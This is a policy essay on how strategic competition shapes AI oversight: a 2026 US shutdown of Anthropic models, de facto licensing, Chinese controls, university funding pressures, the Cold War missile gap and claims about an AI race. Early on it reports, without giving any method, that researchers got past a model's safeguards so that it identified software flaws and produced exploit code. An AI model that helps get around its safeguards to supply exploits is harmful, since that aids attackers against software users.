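| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards | The public could use Fable 5 and selected security partners Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both | Nobody, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality |
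| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | Those organisations could use Mythos 5 and about 20 approved companies GPT-5.6 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 after the government lifts its controls | The public could use Fable 5 again, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | The public could use GPT-5.6 once OpenAI launched it |

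The Commerce Department acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

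Anthropic's later tests support its side. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that one response had included code for exploiting a flaw, and that every other model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Officials may still have feared that someone would soon find a more dangerous way around the safeguards.

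The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thought it had probably sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department demand an export licence immediately without consulting the public. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is unclear whether a foreigner who uses a model on Anthropic's servers is receiving an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to that kind of remote access.

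Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed without a legal order, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

### Safety, secrecy and advantage

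Much of the government's order to Anthropic makes more sense as an attempt to protect an American advantage than as the security measure the government presented it as. The order excluded people by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team could not. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, even though the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem. When officials relaxed the restrictions, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

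The government's intervention probably also improved safety somewhat. Anthropic built a new filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. OpenAI had extra time to test GPT-5.6 with a few users.

The June order covers a narrow range of dangers. The government's test for covered models measures only hacking, the ability that most obviously helps a foreign enemy. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before Anthropic received its letter, Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Loss of control threatens every country,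 but a rule against it might slow American developers, so S would be positive.

The White House has kept more of its AI testing framework secret than security requires. It completed the framework in August but had not released it a month later, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with a non-profit group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The test questions should stay hidden because developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from them, but these reasons don't apply to the threshold for which models are covered. De Mooy (2026) pointed out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules had for decades told companies which strengths of encryption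 they covered, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

### China's controls on firms and researchers

China has had formal approval rules for longer, although it also wants its AI industry to grow. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, including a requirement to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators softened the first draft of the rules before adopting them. The final version exempts systems that companies develop or use but do not offer to the public, so it places few limits on frontier research.

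Other measures keep knowledge inside the country. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, had to hand in their passports. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore, complied with export control rules.

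These restrictions mainly serve political control, secrecy and advantage. The content rules do more to protect the Communist Party from criticism than to protect people from dangerous models. A travel ban doesn't make models safer, and it can reduce safety by keeping Chinese researchers from discussing dangers with foreign colleagues. Chatham House thinks China can't accept international inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. The United States has similar secrets, so AI's strategic importance can increase control within each country while making an agreement between them harder to reach.

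### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now effectively licenses frontier models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center in August, he wrote that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

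Under an ordinary licensing system, a law forbids an activity until an agency approves it, and the applicant can read the criteria and appeal. No American law requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI waited for the government to agree before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. Lee (2026) observed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that this suggested the policy extended beyond Anthropic.

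A company that fears the consequences of refusing a request can reasonably treat it as an order. If the company would lose five times as much from a shutdown as from a short delay, it should accept the delay whenever it thinks the chance of a shutdown if it refuses is above 20 percent. After 12 June, OpenAI had good reason to think the chance was high.

Section 3(c) of the June order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The Center for American Progress called the action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of that promise, but the promise covers only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department appears to have relied on a 2018 export control law. The department therefore probably did not breach the order, although its action made the word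 "voluntary" much less believable.

Conner's description fits the events of June and July 2026 well, but whether it fits later releases depends on a framework that the public can't read. Even the word "licensing" may imply more protection than Anthropic had. A licence normally protects its holder, but Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

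Such discretion also allows favouritism. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to reduce danger. Pete Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the action against it. But revenge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the original report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the government restricted OpenAI's model only two weeks later. Some people in the industry came to miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

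### When importance brings more oversight

Strategic importance tends to weaken rules that would slow every domestic developer to prevent a danger that still seems distant, and to strengthen rules against a danger that officials can see and a rival could exploit. Mythos posed the second kind of danger, because Anthropic had demonstrated the model's hacking ability and foreign spies would want the model. The government could also act quickly with powers it already had, whereas it has no comparable law for stopping a model that might escape its makers' control.

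A government whose companies are well ahead can hold back one model for a few weeks without losing first place, but the same delay is riskier when the lead is small. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Officials ended the Fable 5 shutdown after 19 days, and Rozenshtein thought they wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American industry.

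Oversight depends on people who can judge a model independently, so more government control does not automatically improve it. The American government's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. This might bring the centre more money and attention, but could also make it harder for staff to say that a favoured company's model is dangerous.

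Elections can make it politically riskier for governments to do nothing. In September, Trump responded to public concern with a voluntary accord under which companies largely police themselves, but the incoming Democratic majorities have promised investigations. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, Lau and colleagues reported. Her version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A new cross-party caucus in the House wants to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, so many of the lawmakers who favour regulation still worry about the United States falling behind.

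Rules against loss of control are the hardest to pass under these conditions, because they would slow the leading developers and offer no advantage over a rival. Chatham House expects lasting international rules to emerge only after a crisis. A serious accident could make H look much larger. The rules could also become easier to pass if China adopted a matching rule that American officials could verify, which would bring S close to zero.

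## Universities between open research and national security

University staff want to do research, publish it and teach rather than compete for customers or territory. But they depend on outsiders for money, computing power and students, and those outsiders attach more conditions once they believe a field determines national strength.

| What a university needs | What changes in a strategic field | Who decides | What the university loses by refusing |
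|---|---|---|---|
| Money | More grants serve defence or national goals | Defence and science agencies | Projects, equipment and the jobs that grants pay for |
| Computing power | The largest experiments cost more than it can afford | Companies and agencies that own the machines | The chance to build or study large models |
| Staff | Companies bid for the same researchers | The researchers, once a company makes an offer | Senior people, if it will not raise pay or allow outside work |
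| Students | Governments screen applicants by nationality or background | Visa and security officials | Public funding, if it ignores the rules |
| Permission to publish | Sponsors ask to review or withhold results | The sponsor, if the university signs the contract | The contract and any data that come with it |

### Military money and the choice of questions

The American military became the main sponsor of academic physics during the Second World War and kept funding it afterwards. According to figures from the historian Paul Forman, reproduced in Kaiser's (2020) course *Physics in the 20th Century*, it supplied 96 percent of the funding for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954.

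Forman (1987) argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* that military money moved physicists' work towards techniques and devices that the services wanted, even though the physicists thought they were using the military to pay for their own interests. Charles Townes of Columbia University, for example, had the idea for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, in 1951 while he was in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on very short radio waves.

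Military funding can change what physicists study without anyone giving an order. Suppose a physicist has two ideas and values the second twice as much. If the first has a 50 percent chance of military funding and the second a 10 percent chance of civilian funding, proposing the first has two and a half times the expected value, so she will probably propose it. The historian Daniel Kevles objected in 1990 that Forman was comparing real physics with an imagined pure version. That objection makes it hard to call the change a distortion, but the sponsor still influenced the physicist's choice.

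*The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) traces military funding at MIT and Stanford, where contracts shaped whole departments in fields such as electronics, aeronautics and materials science. The contracts affected what laboratories studied, what professors taught and where graduates went to work. Leslie thought the result was misplaced priorities and missed opportunities. The two universities were among the largest military contractors, so their experience shows how strong the effect could be but may not be typical.

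Oceanography offers clearer examples of neglected questions. The abstract of the historian Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* describes the Navy's support as "both enabling and constricting". The Navy needed to understand the sea floor and the water its submarines moved through, so it paid for work that advanced the theory of plate tectonics and the study of ocean circulation. It was less interested in sea life. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed looking for giant squid with the Navy-funded submersible *Alvin*. Nobody photographed one alive underwater until 2004, as Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* recounts. *Alvin* might not have found any, but the Navy's priorities made a search unlikely.

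Secrecy also limited what oceanographers could publish. The Navy classified detailed depth measurements in the 1950s, so Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen drew their map of the Atlantic floor as a landscape sketch, without exact contours.

Defenders of military funding reply that it also paid for basic science with wide benefits. The Association of American Universities, whose members receive much of this money, points out in *The Laser* that the Defense Department funded the basic research behind the laser long before anyone thought of DVD players. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the government spent more on physics and engineering. American universities produced about 500 physics PhDs in 1960 and 1,600 in 1970, according to a history published by Optica, a scientific society. Even *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of Oreskes's book in *Issues in Science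 and Technology*, calls the Navy's partnership with oceanographers fruitful.

Both sides can be right, because a sponsor can increase the total amount of science and still leave some subjects neglected. Historians can't know what civilian sponsors would have funded during the Cold War, and those sponsors might have spent much less. It is easier to show that universities depended on defence money. When the government cut defence research before Sputnik, Boston University closed its optics laboratory, and former members of the group formed the core of a new company, Itek.

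Some universities eventually gave up military work. After protests in 1969, Stanford cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and MIT made its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, independent in 1973. Both organisations continued to work for the military, but the universities no longer had any say over the research. MIT kept another large defence centre, Lincoln Laboratory.

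### Computing power and the move to industry

During the Cold War, the military needed universities because they did much of the most advanced research. The internet began in 1969 with a Defense Department network that linked four university computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) contrasts this with AI, arguing that private firms built the foundations of today's models with their own money for commercial purposes.

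Universities have fallen behind companies in producing notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 such models for 2025, of which companies made 87, universities made one, and five were joint projects. The count uses Epoch AI's list, which selects models partly for state-of-the-art performance and so leaves out much useful academic work. Universities still wrote 68 percent of AI publications in 2024. The number of company papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, perhaps partly because companies now publish less about their best models. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce the results or check safety claims.

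Computing power is the main reason for the gap. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones in 2021. *$100K or 100 Days*, a 2024 study by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that most had only a few AI chips. It also showed that four good chips could train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in 18 days. That is enough for many experiments, but the largest models whose size is public have about a thousand times as many parameters, and some abilities and dangers may appear only in large models.

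A university can refuse to depend on companies for computing power, but its researchers then have to work on smaller models, on different questions or on models that companies let anyone download.

Governments can supply the computing power instead. In January 2023 an American task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about that much on capital projects in little more than a day. The National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot in January 2024. Its donors included Nvidia and Microsoft, so the programme relied partly on the industry it was meant to make researchers less dependent on.

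A July 2026 law in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, Landtag NRW's *Gesetz betreffend die Stärkung der Hochschullandschaft* (2026), lets the state's science ministry assign the running of AI models for universities to particular public institutions. A university that does not run such a service itself may then get it only from those institutions.

Researchers have left universities for the computing power and pay that companies offer. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. Companies have sometimes hired whole groups, as when Uber recruited about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre in 2015. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied the departures of AI professors from 2004 to 2018 and found that students at the affected universities went on to start fewer AI companies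 and raise less money.

The trend toward industry may be reversing. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, and the new graduates took academic jobs rather than industry ones, according to an online summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Two years are too few to show a lasting change. More academics will also be competing for the computing power that universities have.

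### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy manages the mission and runs both civilian laboratories and the ones that design nuclear weapons. The mission's goals combine energy, basic science and national security, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

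The Genesis Mission's first call drew more than 5,000 submissions, according to Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* (2026). The US Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July 2026, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of them, government laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. In October the department added 12 larger projects, which will share $159 million over three years. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* put the first year's total at $434 million. Most of the grants last only nine months, so recipients will soon need to find more money.

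The choice of projects resembles the Cold War pattern. Several projects have obvious strategic uses, such as extracting rare-earth elements from American sources and designing microchips that survive radiation in space. But an MIT team will use its grant for basic physics with no obvious military use, calculating the behaviour of quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

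Most of these scientists will use AI to study something else. The programme therefore gives universities more access to advanced computing but does little to help them examine frontier models or compete with the companies that build them.

The department also plans to pay for about 100 PhD students from 2027. The fellowships are for domestic students, who must spend time at a government laboratory and at a company, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026). Students would finish in four years instead of the usual six or seven. UA.News reported that universities will be responsible if students take longer, though the students will keep their support. Taking part would give a university department less freedom over whom to admit and how long a thesis should take, but declining would mean losing the fellowships and perhaps the contacts with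 laboratories and companies that help graduates find jobs.

How easily researchers can refuse funding also depends on what other money is available. Trump's budget request for 2026 would have cut funding for the National Science Foundation, the main civilian sponsor of academic computer science, by more than half. Congress largely rejected the cut. If it had passed, researchers who disliked the Genesis Mission's priorities would have had fewer other sources of funding.

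### Chinese defence universities and American security rules

China ties some universities directly to its armed forces. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defence industry. They include Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. In 2019 Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, estimated that the seven spent about half of their research budgets on defence. Their leaders have little freedom to refuse defence work, because the state appoints them and provides much of the universities' funding.

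The drawbacks of this arrangement come mostly from foreign restrictions. In 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Harbin Institute of Technology, and the American maker of MATLAB, a standard program for engineering calculations, withdrew the university's access. Students lost the program even if they did not work on weapons.

Washington had also begun to restrict who could come to the United States to study and do research. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers who had links to institutions that support China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The government did not publish a list of these institutions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Someone who chose Beihang at 18 for its engineering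 courses could be refused a visa several years later, and an American university that had offered them a place would have no say in the decision.

American universities also have to watch their own staff and partners. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 required institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run research-security programmes, which cover areas such as foreign travel and cybersecurity. Researchers must disclose foreign jobs and funding when they apply for grants. Few large universities could refuse these conditions, because no other sponsor could replace the federal government.

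Research security rules address a real problem, since foreign governments have secretly recruited researchers and stolen results. But enforcement can frighten people who have done nothing wrong. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, with hiding links to China, and they dropped the case a year later. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and many people who think about leaving never do.

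Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year. The figures don't separate the effect of visa rules from that of better opportunities elsewhere. The government has sent mixed signals. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. That August, Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome and that colleges needed them to survive.

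Under a 1985 order by President Reagan, the US government should leave unclassified basic research open as far as possible. American export rules also exempt research that researchers are free to publish. If a university lets a sponsor veto publication, it can lose this exemption. It may then need a licence before a student from China or Iran can see certain technology in its own laboratory. Universities have good reason to refuse such clauses, since they can limit who is allowed to work on a project.

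China's defence universities and the American response to them resemble a security dilemma between two research systems. If Americans exclude Chinese scientists for fear of losing military secrets, some of those scientists will build up laboratories in China, and Chinese officials will have more reason to keep their best people at home. This can happen even if neither government wants less science.

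### German civil clauses

Many German universities have promised not to do military research. These promises, called civil clauses, arose in response to universities' role in Nazi armament and spread through student and trade-union campaigns. According to *Civil Clause*, a guide by the student union AStA Universität Paderborn, only 12 universities had one in 2009, and more than 70 have one now.

The clauses are often weaker than they sound. The Technical University of Berlin adopted its clause in 1991. A government answer to a parliamentary question, Senat von Berlin's *Zivilklausel und Freiheit von Forschung und Lehre* (2026), explains how it works:

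1. Researchers who apply for outside money declare whether their project is mainly civilian or military.
2. If there are signs of a military purpose, the university checks the project. This happens two or three times a year.
3. The researchers clear up the doubts, or the university agrees a civilian purpose with the sponsor in the contract.
4. The university's president makes the final decision, and has approved the great majority of disputed projects.

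The university does not check research that departments fund from their own budgets. It also allows basic research that might later have military uses, as long as military use is not the main aim. No researcher has gone to court over the clause. The clause therefore restricts research less than its critics suggest, although some people may avoid proposing military projects because they expect the university to reject them.

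Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made refusing military research harder to defend. In July 2024, Bavaria passed a law that bans civil clauses and says universities should cooperate with the army. They must cooperate if the state's science ministry, at the army's request, finds it necessary for national security. Aussiedlerbote's *Bavarian state parliament passes Bundeswehr law* noted that no Bavarian university had a civil clause.

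Bavaria's constitutional court struck down the compulsory part on 3 March 2026 (VerfGH München, *Teilweise erfolgreiche Popularklage gegen Vorschriften zur Kooperation von Schulen und Hochschulen*, 2026). Its main reason was that only the federal parliament may make laws on defence, so a similar federal law might survive. The judges left the general request to cooperate in place. They dismissed the challenge to the ban on civil clauses as inadmissible, but said that such a ban gives individual researchers more freedom because each can still choose purely civilian work. That is true of a professor with secure funding, but less so of a junior researcher whose only available job is on a military project.

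Other universities have dropped their civil clauses, which are promises to work only for civilian and peaceful purposes, without a ban forcing them to. On 8 July 2026 the senate of Paderborn University, in North Rhine-Westphalia, replaced its clause with a statement that the university contributes to a peaceful and democratic society. The student union had warned before the vote that keeping the clause could exclude the university from future government funding for dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. The case shows how the prospect of funding can influence a university before anyone has offered it. The state's new law, passed later that month, allows universities to commit themselves to a society that is secure "internally and externally". Tigge's *Stellungnahme zur Abschaffung der Zivilklausel* (2026), a motion in the student parliament, criticised the university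 for relying on its own employment lawyer for the view that civil clauses were unconstitutional.

A university that drops its clause against military research may still be unready to do it. Two-thirds of German universities lack suitable facilities for security-related research, such as protected laboratories and computer systems, according to a survey in Stifterverband's *Mit Sicherheit zu mehr Innovationen* (2025). In HRK's *On security-related research and development at universities* (2026), the German university rectors insisted that each institution should decide for itself whether to take part, and suggested shared secure centres for those that want to. They also warned that secrecy could harm young researchers, who need publications to get jobs. Scientists for Future's *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2026) goes further and calls for most military research to take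 place outside public universities. MIT and Stanford made a similar separation with their laboratories in the 1970s, which kept the campuses more open but did not reduce the military work.

### European, Japanese and Korean funding

The European Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, Horizon Europe, funds only work with a civilian focus. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a €175 billion successor that could also support dual-use projects. The Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Empfehlung des Rates über einen Rahmen der Europäischen Union* (2026) describes research as increasingly tied to power and geopolitical influence.

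A clause like Berlin's, which depends on a project's main purpose, would probably still allow most of this work. A university with a stricter clause might have to turn down some of the grants, and its researchers could then lose their places in the international teams that apply for them.

Japan shows how a refusal to do military research can weaken over time. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 and 1967 that scientists should not do research for war. In 2015 the defence ministry began offering grants for basic research with possible defence uses, and universities sent in 58 applications that year. The council reaffirmed its position in 2017 and criticised how closely officials would supervise the projects. In 2018 Hokkaido University gave up a grant for research on reducing the drag on ships, and applications from universities fell to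 12.

By 2025, university applications for the Japanese defence ministry's research grants had risen to 123. The government had increased the grant money, while its basic support for national universities was well below the level of 2004. China's military growth and the war in Ukraine had also changed opinion about defence. The Science Council of Japan softened its position in 2022, when its president wrote that it was no longer practical to divide research simply into civilian and military. Universities could refuse the grants while the sums were small and most other universities refused too. As the grants grew and more universities applied, those that still refused gave up more money and had less effect on what research the ministry could fund.

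Pressure from other scientists can have the opposite effect and lead a university to limit its military work. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would stop working with KAIST until its president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He gave that assurance within days, the researchers ended the boycott, and KAIST kept the centre. The boycott required little of each researcher, and KAIST could meet their demand without giving up its defence partner, so the case is weak evidence that scientists could stop a programme that a government considered essential.

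## How beliefs about a race create pressure

Laboratories, companies, governments and universities all act on what they think their rivals will do. In the earlier inequality, p (the chance that a rival builds) and L (the loss from lacking the technology when the rival has it) are beliefs that can be wrong.

Suppose two countries each build if they think the chance that the other will build is above 30 percent, like the actor in the first example. If both put that chance at 20 percent, neither builds, but if both put it at 40 percent, both build. In each case, what the other country does seems to confirm the estimate. The countries want the same things in both cases. A false rumour that raised both estimates from 20 to 40 percent would therefore start a real race, which would make the rumour look true.

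### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet Union announced a successful test in August 1957 and launched two satellites that autumn. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that mass production of ICBMs had begun. American analysts accepted his claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA.

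An official estimate from February 1960 predicted how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. The Air Force disagreed about the later years and gave its own figures. The second column shows the numbers American analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force estimate | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
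| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Some of these mistakes were reasonable. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, so analysts assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. But the missile was too cumbersome, and Soviet leaders built only a few launchers while they waited for a better missile. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights ended when the Soviet Union shot down a plane in May 1960.

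The lack of evidence should still have counted for more. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites without confirming one operational site outside the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to half a million construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. The Air Force concluded that the missiles existed but the searchers had not found them.

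Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, settled the matter in 1961. That September, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (Office of the Historian, 1961) lowered the estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief still thought there had been about 50 that summer, partly because he took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial missile force. But a weak state can also act aggressively to hide its weakness, and Penkovsky had said that Khrushchev was bluffing.

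Several parties benefited from the belief. A large Soviet threat strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, and senators including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson used the issue against President Eisenhower. Khrushchev could make threats with missiles he did not have. Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a low figure suited them, but their prediction of 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1963 was much closer to the truth than the Air Force's prediction of 700.

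Writers disagree about whether Kennedy believed in the missile gap when he campaigned on it in 1960. Reeves says in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy was lying, because CIA briefers had told him there was no gap. However, the CIA director's preferred forecast that August was 400 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, and Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof that there was no gap came only from a satellite mission in late 1961. Kennedy could have been sincerely worried and also aware that the issue helped him.

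The belief led the United States to build more missiles. Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris programmes in early 1961, and the build-up continued after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that better information about Soviet plans would have made such a large arsenal unnecessary. The Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. Penkovsky had warned that the Soviet Union would eventually build many missiles anyway, so the false belief probably made the race faster and larger rather than starting it.

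### Three claims about the AI race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning that talk of an AI race could be harmful. Their paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguishes the dangers of such talk from those of an actual race. An actual race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. Talk of a race can make cooperation harder even if nobody is racing, and it can start one.

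Critics have since made three claims that people often run together:

- China is not pursuing the same goal as the American laboratories.
- Being first matters less than using AI widely.
- The story of a race serves those who tell it.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. If China has a different goal, p is lower than American officials think. If wide use matters more than being first, L and the first-mover advantage, F, are smaller. The claim about who benefits gives a reason people might overestimate these numbers, but it doesn't show that they have.

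### China's aims

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought that the race to AGI was real but that it was between American companies.

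Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave a similar account in his April 2026 testimony to Congress, which Brookings published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. He described Chinese races to make models more efficient, to get people and firms to use them, and to build AI into physical things. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI, but he thought most of the industry and Chinese policymakers cared more about these three goals.

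Chan attributed this focus partly to a shortage of computing power and capital, so Chinese aims could change if companies got more chips. Officials in Washington also can't rule out a secret programme, though one large enough to match the American laboratories would need data centres and power supplies that satellites could probably detect.

A country can pursue AI strategically without aiming for AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published a staff paper, *Two Loops* (2026), arguing that China's AI models and its manufacturing strengthen each other. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models, so factories and robots can use them cheaply and generate real-world data in return. In 2024, the commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, on evidence that Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*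 called threadbare. *Two Loops* is better supported by what China is visibly doing, but it gives less reason to rush to build AGI.

### What a lead is worth

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), two American law professors argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. The release of o1 had shown competitors that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. Customers can also switch between AI models fairly easily, which makes it harder for the first company to release a new kind of model to keep them.

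Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. They also say that AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a large one, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit the effect. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, makes this possibility more serious than it looked in May 2026.

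Estimates suggest that American models have had only a short lead over Chinese ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Estimates vary with the tests and period used, and comparisons of public models leave out those that laboratories have not released. Still, outsiders can download and test many of the best Chinese models, whereas American analysts in 1960 had to guess about missiles they had never seen.

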